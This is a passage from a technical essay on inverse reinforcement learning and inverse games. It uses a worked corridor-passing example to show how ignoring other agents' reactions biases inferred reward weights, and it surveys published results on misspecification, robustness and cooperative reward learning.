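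Ren and Kamgarpour also show how errors grow when the observer has to estimate the players' rules from recordings. Halving the error in the estimated rules takes about four times as many recordings. The resulting error in the costs is at most proportional to the error in the rules, as long as the same constraints on the costs remain binding. Because the method works backwards through the game, the guarantee is weaker for earlier moments. If each step of a 20-step game has a 99% chance of staying within the bound, the guaranteed chance for the earliest costs is only 82%.

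This bound compares the estimated costs with those the algorithm would have found from the exact rules, and those may differ from the players' true costs. In a simulation of three cars at an intersection, the average error in the reconstructed trajectories was 0.47 with 20 recordings, 0.10 with 100, and 0.07 with the exact rules. More recordings improve the predictions, but they can't determine which of the equivalent costs the drivers actually had.

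### What a good fit can't show

An observer cannot rely on a large optimality residual to reveal a wrong model. In the corridor, replay left no residual because one free weight can always satisfy a single equation.

With more equations than weights, the residual can be positive, but it still doesn't measure the bias. In the earlier formula, A contains the slopes for the free weights and ΔMw* is the reaction term that the observer leaves out. The least-squares fit splits this missing term into two parts:

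bias = A⁺ΔMw*

remaining residual = −(I − AA⁺)ΔMw*

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix AA⁺ picks out the part of the missing term that the observer's features can imitate. The fit absorbs that part into the weights, which causes the bias. Only the part that the features can't imitate remains in the residual. A small residual therefore can't validate the obstacle assumption, because the errors that bias the weights are the ones the residual doesn't show.

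This happened when the woman passed one man looking at his phone and another who was paying attention. With clearance as the only free feature, the fit left residuals of 1.75 and −1.98. Adding the dirty wall as a second free feature brought both residuals to zero but moved the clearance weight from 0.82 to 4, further from the true value of 1.

The same formula applies to a game model, with ΔM now containing that model's errors, such as wrong assumptions about the agents' foresight or their beliefs about one another. A large residual shows that something is wrong, but it is not enough to identify the cause, because noise, a missing feature and an ignored reaction can all produce one. Molloy and colleagues describe handling wrong dynamics or features as an important open problem for inverse games.

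Predicting new encounters is a better test only if the man reacts differently in them than he did before. Otherwise, replay with the wrong weight of 0.6 will still predict the woman's step perfectly.

### Experiments that could tell the models apart

Researchers could test whether the woman plans for the man's reaction by replacing him with an actor who does not react to her. The actor would follow a line marked on the floor that bends aside by 2.94 units, the same distance the man moved aside when he was free to react. The woman would see the line and know that the actor will follow it whatever she does.

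If her weight is 0.6 and she never planned for a reaction, she will step 2.65 units, as before. If her weight is 1 and she had been counting on the man to make up for a short step, she will step 3.53 units. The two explanations fit the original encounter equally well, but their predictions here differ by almost nine centimetres.

Researchers could also measure how much of the reaction people foresee instead of assuming all or nothing. Let κ be the fraction that she foresees, so that

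step ÷ shortfall = w(1 + κs)

A robot could follow a marked line in some trials and react with a slope of −0.4 in others, with enough practice for her to learn both behaviours. If the ratio is 1 when the robot follows the line and 0.8 when it reacts, her weight is 1 and she foresees half of the reaction. If she also discounts the clearance because it comes later, the estimate of κ doesn't change, but her apparent weight is γw.

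The models differ in how far they predict she will step before the man has done anything unexpected. Surprising her halfway through to see whether she adjusts wouldn't be enough to tell them apart, because a walker who plans without considering how others will react can still notice that the man has stayed in the way and make a new plan.

To test whether mistaken beliefs cause a deadlock, researchers could instead show each of two drivers which lane the other is aiming for and see whether the deadlock disappears, as it did in the simulations by Khan and colleagues when both cars had the right beliefs. If the drivers stay deadlocked even when they know each other's targets, a misunderstanding can't be the reason.

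Some existing experiments supply half of the comparison. Huber and colleagues had people avoid a walker who didn't react, and Sadigh recorded a driver among scripted cars. The other half would require the same people to meet partners who do react, and to know which kind of partner they were facing, because otherwise the two conditions could look the same.

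## What happens when the biased weights are used

Researchers may use inferred weights to predict how the same people will act in the same setting, to plan a robot's movements around them, or to learn what they value. In the corridor, an observer who replays the man's path infers a clearance weight of 0.6 for the woman instead of 1, because she expected him to make up for a short step on her part. The table compares the steps that weight predicts with the steps she takes, in units of 10 centimetres.

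| Encounter and model | Predicted step | Actual step |
|---|---|---|
| Same man, his path replayed | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Same man, in a game where she foresees his reaction | 1.78 | 2.65 |
| A man who never moves | 3.75 | 5.00 |
| A more obliging man (slope −0.8), his path replayed | 0.87 | 0.38 |

The biased weight fits the original encounter perfectly, but the game model predicts too short a step with it because his reaction is counted twice. The observer has already lowered her weight to explain the short step, and in the game model she steps less again because she expects him to react.

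A man who never moves won't make up for a short step, so she takes a longer one than the observer expects. She takes a shorter step than the observer expects with the more obliging man, and an observer who had recorded only those encounters would have inferred a weight of 0.2. The replayed weight therefore describes her behavior with a particular partner, and it applies only to partners from whom she expects the same reaction slope.

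### Fitting with obstacles, then planning with a game

A planner can't replay a path that the man hasn't taken yet, so it has to predict both people. If it solves for a simultaneous equilibrium, using the biased weight of 0.6 for her and the correct 2/3 for him, it predicts steps of 2.65 and 2.94, exactly the steps they took. As in replay, the planner evaluates each person's step while holding the other's fixed, so the mistakes in the weights and the planner cancel.

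This partly supports inferring rewards with other agents as fixed obstacles and then planning with a game, a practice that Neumeyer and colleagues criticised. Schwarting and colleagues' planner and reward inference both rely on this condition, so they should agree in encounters like the recorded ones. They may disagree once a self-driving car replaces one of the drivers, because people may expect it to react differently.

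The angle that Schwarting and colleagues use for selfishness and altruism can absorb the missing reaction too. Suppose an observer knows both walkers' true weights and infers only the woman's angle φ, with the man's step held fixed. Her step is optimal if

cos φ × (4.41 − 2.65) + sin φ × ⅔ × 4.41 = 0

which gives an angle of −31 degrees. On this scale, 0 degrees is purely selfish and −45 is competitive, which describes someone who wants to come out ahead of the other person. The woman has no such wish. She is purely selfish and expects the man to react.

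In 92 recorded merges, Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others (P < 0.002). Drivers who push into a gap because they expect the car behind to brake would produce the same pattern, so the finding may partly reflect foresight. The angles also changed within seconds, which a lasting attitude towards other people is unlikely to do. One driver looked selfish, became more altruistic while dropping back to let a car in, and looked selfish again after the merge.

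The harm from a wrong weight depends on how the planner uses it. Suppose a robot with the man's preferences commits to its step first and lets the woman respond. With her true weight, it would step 1.43 units. With the biased weight of 0.6, it predicts less help from her and steps 2.07 units, which wastes some effort but leaves more clearance than it predicted. If the bias had instead raised the weight to 1.4, the robot would have stepped only 1.04 units and predicted a shortfall of 3.73, but the actual shortfall would have been 4.48.

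Someone might also build a robot to behave as the woman would. If it meets a man who stands still, it steps 3.75 instead of 5. Under her true weights, its cost is 53.1 instead of 50, only 6% more, because her cost changes little near the best step. But the man's cost rises by 56%, from 16.7 to 26.0, because the robot was not minimising his cost.

*Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies this kind of transfer for several agents with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. It derives a limit on how much the agents' costs can change when inferred weights are used in a slightly different system. The limit grows in proportion to the errors in the weights and the change in the dynamics. This offers some reassurance about small errors, but an observer who uses replay doesn't know how large the errors in the weights are.

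### What the observer would conclude about a person

The woman's true weight on clearance is 1, and the man's is 2/3. Using replay, the observer infers 0.6 for her and 2/3 for him, and wrongly concludes that he is the more careful of the two, because her reliance on him to give way looks like less concern about a collision.

A robot that acted on this conclusion would give her too little room. Suppose she is standing still with a heavy box, and a passing robot weighs its own effort against her clearance as it believes she would. It would leave her 50 centimetres using the true weight but only 37.5 using the inferred one. The same mistake could harm pedestrians who step onto a crossing because they trust drivers to stop. In the data, they would appear not to mind cars coming close, so a car trained on it might come closer.

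An agent that moves to influence others can appear to value the movement itself. For example, a driver who edges into a junction to make others stop may seem to enjoy edging forward. In the earlier example, agent 1 walked to 10 only to draw agent 2 along, and an observer with the wrong features concluded that agent 1 wanted to reach 20. If agent 2 goes home, agent 1 has no reason to move, but the inferred reward still predicts a walk to 10. A robot that tried to help by carrying agent 1 to 20 would achieve nothing agent 1 wanted.

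Ren and Kamgarpour describe a related ambiguity. A driver may turn sharply because of where they want to go, or only because another car is in the way. Their method separates the driver's goal from the effect of a shared rule against collisions, if the observer already knows the rule. In the corridor, the equivalent would be knowing in advance how much clearance both people must keep.

### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

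A model is misspecified if it is wrong about how behaviour follows from reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which misspecifications still lead to a usable reward when data is unlimited. Their strictest test is whether the inferred reward ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true one. The inferred weight of 0.6 fails this test. Suppose the man never moves. Under the true weight, stepping 6 units costs the woman 52 and stepping 3 costs her 58, so she prefers 6. Under the inferred weight, stepping 6 costs 45.6 and stepping 3 costs 38.4, so the observer thinks she would prefer 3.

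Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong noise level in a maximum-entropy model is harmless, as long as the scale of the reward is free to adjust. No other misspecification of these models passes the strict test. A weaker test requires only that the inferred reward have the same best policies as the true one. One common version of the noisy-choice model passes this test for any agent that tries every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour fails both tests under any misspecification.

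Both tests assume the observer has the dynamics right. For the woman, the man's reactions are part of the dynamics, so an observer who replays his path has the dynamics wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that nearly all behavioural models fail even the weaker test when the dynamics are wrong. They also show that, even if the observer's original assumptions were correct, the standard models can't guarantee the correct optimal policies after the dynamics change, for example when a new partner reacts differently.

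These tests don't distinguish between small and large errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. They prove that if the assumed dynamics are even slightly wrong, the error in the inferred reward is not guaranteed to stay below any threshold under 0.5, a distance at which two rewards are nearly unrelated.

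Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes, and the observer assumes even odds. Adding 1,000 to the reward for the first outcome and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the second doesn't change the action's average reward, so it doesn't affect the fit. But if the real odds are 51 to 49 in favor of the first outcome, the change makes the action look 20 units better than it is.

Something similar can happen with ordinary features. When the woman passed one man who was looking at his phone and another who reacted to her, allowing for an aversion to the dirty wall gave a clearance weight of 4 instead of 1. If the second man's reaction slope is s, the inferred clearance weight is

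(2 + s)/(−s)

A slope of −0.4 gives 4, but a slope of −0.04 gives 49, with a wall aversion of 480. The weaker reaction distorts the weights more because it makes the two encounters almost identical. The observer then has to explain a small difference in her steps by an even smaller difference in the shortfalls, which requires very large weights. These weights fit both encounters exactly. But if she later wanted only 5 units of clearance from a man who never moves, the observer would predict from them a step of 1 centimetre, whereas she would take a step of 25 centimetres.

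Without the wall feature, the same weak reaction gives a clearance weight of 0.98. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid their negative results, but the restricted set still has to contain the true reward. An observer who left out the wall feature would be wrong about a woman who really did dislike the wall.

### When a small mistake stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also begin with a worst case: for any recorded data with continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes but whose true weights are very far from the inferred ones. They consider this case unlikely in practice, because the person's behaviour would have to differ from what the observer assumes only at the exact actions in the data.

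They then assume that the likelihood has a single, well-defined peak as the weights vary. Let c be the minimum curvature of the log-likelihood. In that case

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × divergence

where the divergence measures how much the person's real behaviour differs from the observer's model at the true weights, averaged over the situations the person encounters. If the difference comes from wrong dynamics, the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the dynamics.

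The curvature c explains why the two corridor examples behave differently. When only the clearance weight is inferred, changing it has a noticeable effect on the predicted steps, so the likelihood has a clear peak. With the wall feature and two nearly identical encounters, raising both weights together hardly changes the predictions. The likelihood is then almost flat in that direction, so c is close to zero and the limit allows a very large error.

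The limit can be loose even with a reasonable c. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the guarantee for wrong dynamics allows a divergence of up to 1,000 times the error in the dynamics. Hong and colleagues found much milder effects in experiments with simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go astray in a grid world, or who misjudged the power of a spacecraft's engines in a landing game. Smaller modelling errors generally came with smaller reward errors.

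They also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made the observer's model more like the real players, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate. But each of these tasks had only one unknown reward parameter, so an error could not spread from one feature to another as it did with the wall.

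Skalse and Abate object that the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to whether the rewards rank behaviour alike, and that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have. These are fair objections to a general guarantee. How strongly they apply to the obstacle assumption depends largely on how many features the observer allows and how varied the encounters are. A neural network that can represent almost any reward is closer to Skalse and Abate's worst case than a model with two or three well-separated features is.

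### Copying the effects of someone else's reaction

The question for a robot may be how well it performs with the inferred reward, whatever the error in the weights. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a learner that watches an expert in one environment and then acts in another. The learner tries to match how often the expert visited each state. They prove that the resulting loss is at most

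γR/(1 − γ)² × mismatch

where γ is the discount factor, R is the largest possible reward and the mismatch is the largest difference between the two environments' transition probabilities.

In their example, one action leads to a good state with a reward of 1 at every later step, and another leads to a bad state with a reward of −1 at every later step. Suppose the good action fails 10% of the time for the expert, leading to the bad state, but never fails for the learner. The expert always chooses the good action. To match the expert's visits to the bad state, the learner deliberately chooses the bad action 10% of the time. With γ = 0.9, its expected discounted return is 7.2, compared with 9 if it always chose the good action.

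The learner has mistaken bad luck for a preference. In the corridor, the observer makes a similar mistake by attributing the whole shortfall to the woman, although it also depended on how the man would respond. The loss in the example is 1.8, while the general limit is 18. Both grow in proportion to the mismatch, but the limit can be much larger than the actual loss.

To correct for this, Viano and colleagues train the learner with an imaginary opponent that occasionally takes over and makes the worst possible move. In the example, an opponent that takes over 10% of the time accounts for all the visits to the bad state, so the learner can choose the good action every time. In grid-world tests, this method worked better than the standard one when the mismatch was large, but sometimes slightly worse when it was small.

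To use this method in the corridor, the observer would have to decide how often the opponent should take over, which requires a rough idea of how strongly the man reacts. An opponent that makes the worst move is also a poor model of a man who steps aside predictably. The method protects the learner's performance but doesn't recover the woman's weight.

Modelling the reaction correctly would help more. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various systematic biases, such as short-sightedness. When the observer knew which bias a person had, it sometimes inferred their reward even more accurately than a rational person's. Wrongly assuming that the person was noisily rational harmed inference much more than the biases themselves did. Inferring the woman's reward weights also depends on modelling correctly how she chooses, even though her foresight isn't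 irrational.

### When the learner is one of the agents

A robot that learns from people while moving among them changes the behaviour it is learning from. Suppose a robot takes the man's place and moves second. It values clearance as much as it thinks the woman does, and she comes to know how it reacts. After each day's encounters, it infers her weight again by replaying its own recorded path. If its current estimate is ŵ, its reaction slope is −ŵ/(1 + ŵ), so the next estimate is

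1/(1 + ŵ)

Even if the robot starts from the correct weight of 1, its next estimates are 0.5, 0.67, 0.6 and 0.63, and they settle at about 0.62. When the robot estimates that she cares more about clearance, it does more to make up for her short steps, which then makes her seem to care less.

Unlike an outside observer, the robot knows its own reaction rule and doesn't have to estimate it. Dividing each estimate by 1 + s, with s taken from that rule, gives the correct weight of 1 straight away, provided she fully foresees the robot's reaction.

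People may also change their behaviour to teach the robot. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best strategy if the human acts as though the robot didn't exist. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this is generally not the human's best strategy, so designers should expect people to act differently.

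In one example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But if the robot takes that as a clear preference for paperclips, it will make 90 of them, worth 46.8. By making one of each, worth 1, the person gives up 0.04 but can lead the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50.

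An observer who treated the robot's output as fixed could explain that choice only if the person valued both items equally. This observer leaves out the same reaction term whose omission biased the woman's inferred reward weight. Here, though, the person and the robot both want the robot to learn what the person values, whereas the woman in the corridor gains nothing from being understood.

It isn't safe to assume that a person is teaching, even though people sometimes do. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare a literal person, who just pursues the goal, with a pedagogic one, who tries to make the goal clear. In one example, a robot tries to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed by watching someone walk to a destination. If it is allowed, a literal person walks on the grass half the time, but a pedagogic person always does, to show the robot that it's allowed.

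Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to both possibilities and then sees the person take the pavement. The probability that the grass is forbidden rises to two-thirds if the robot assumes a literal person, and to one if it assumes a pedagogic person. If the grass is actually allowed and a literal person happened to prefer the pavement that day, the pedagogic assumption makes the robot certain that the grass is forbidden when it isn't.

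Milli and Dragan prove that, when the human and the robot share the same payoff, mistaking a teacher for someone who is simply pursuing a goal never does worse than the opposite mistake. A robot that takes behaviour literally does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching, and with the latter it does at least as well as a robot that assumes it is being taught. In data from sixty people who moved through grid worlds with safe and dangerous tiles, the literal robot did at least as well as the one that assumed teaching, even when people were trying to teach. Milli and Dragan suggest that this is because people vary in how much they teach. They also found that a model that predicts people's behaviour better doesn't necessarily lead to better inferences about their goals.

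The proof requires a shared payoff and a person who is trying to help the robot, so it doesn't show that replay is safer than a game model. In the corridor, the estimate is off by a factor of 1.67 whether the model ignores the woman's foresight or assumes foresight she doesn't have.

In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) drop the requirement that both sides want the same thing. One of their examples is a car and a pedestrian who cross paths on the way to different places. The learner plays a game with the other agent, records how that agent responds, and looks for the reward that best explains those responses within the game. It then adjusts the reward that guides its own play so that it does better on its real objective, and repeats.

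Each adjustment changes how the other agent behaves in the next round, and so changes the data. Mao and colleagues account for this effect when they work out which way to adjust. They prove that the procedure converges at a rate of 1/√K after K rounds, so halving the remaining error can take about four times as many rounds.

With this approach, the robot in the corridor would avoid settling at 0.62, because its model of the woman includes her response to its rule. The method still assumes that she responds as the game predicts, so if she is wrong about what the robot wants, the robot could mistake her error for a preference.
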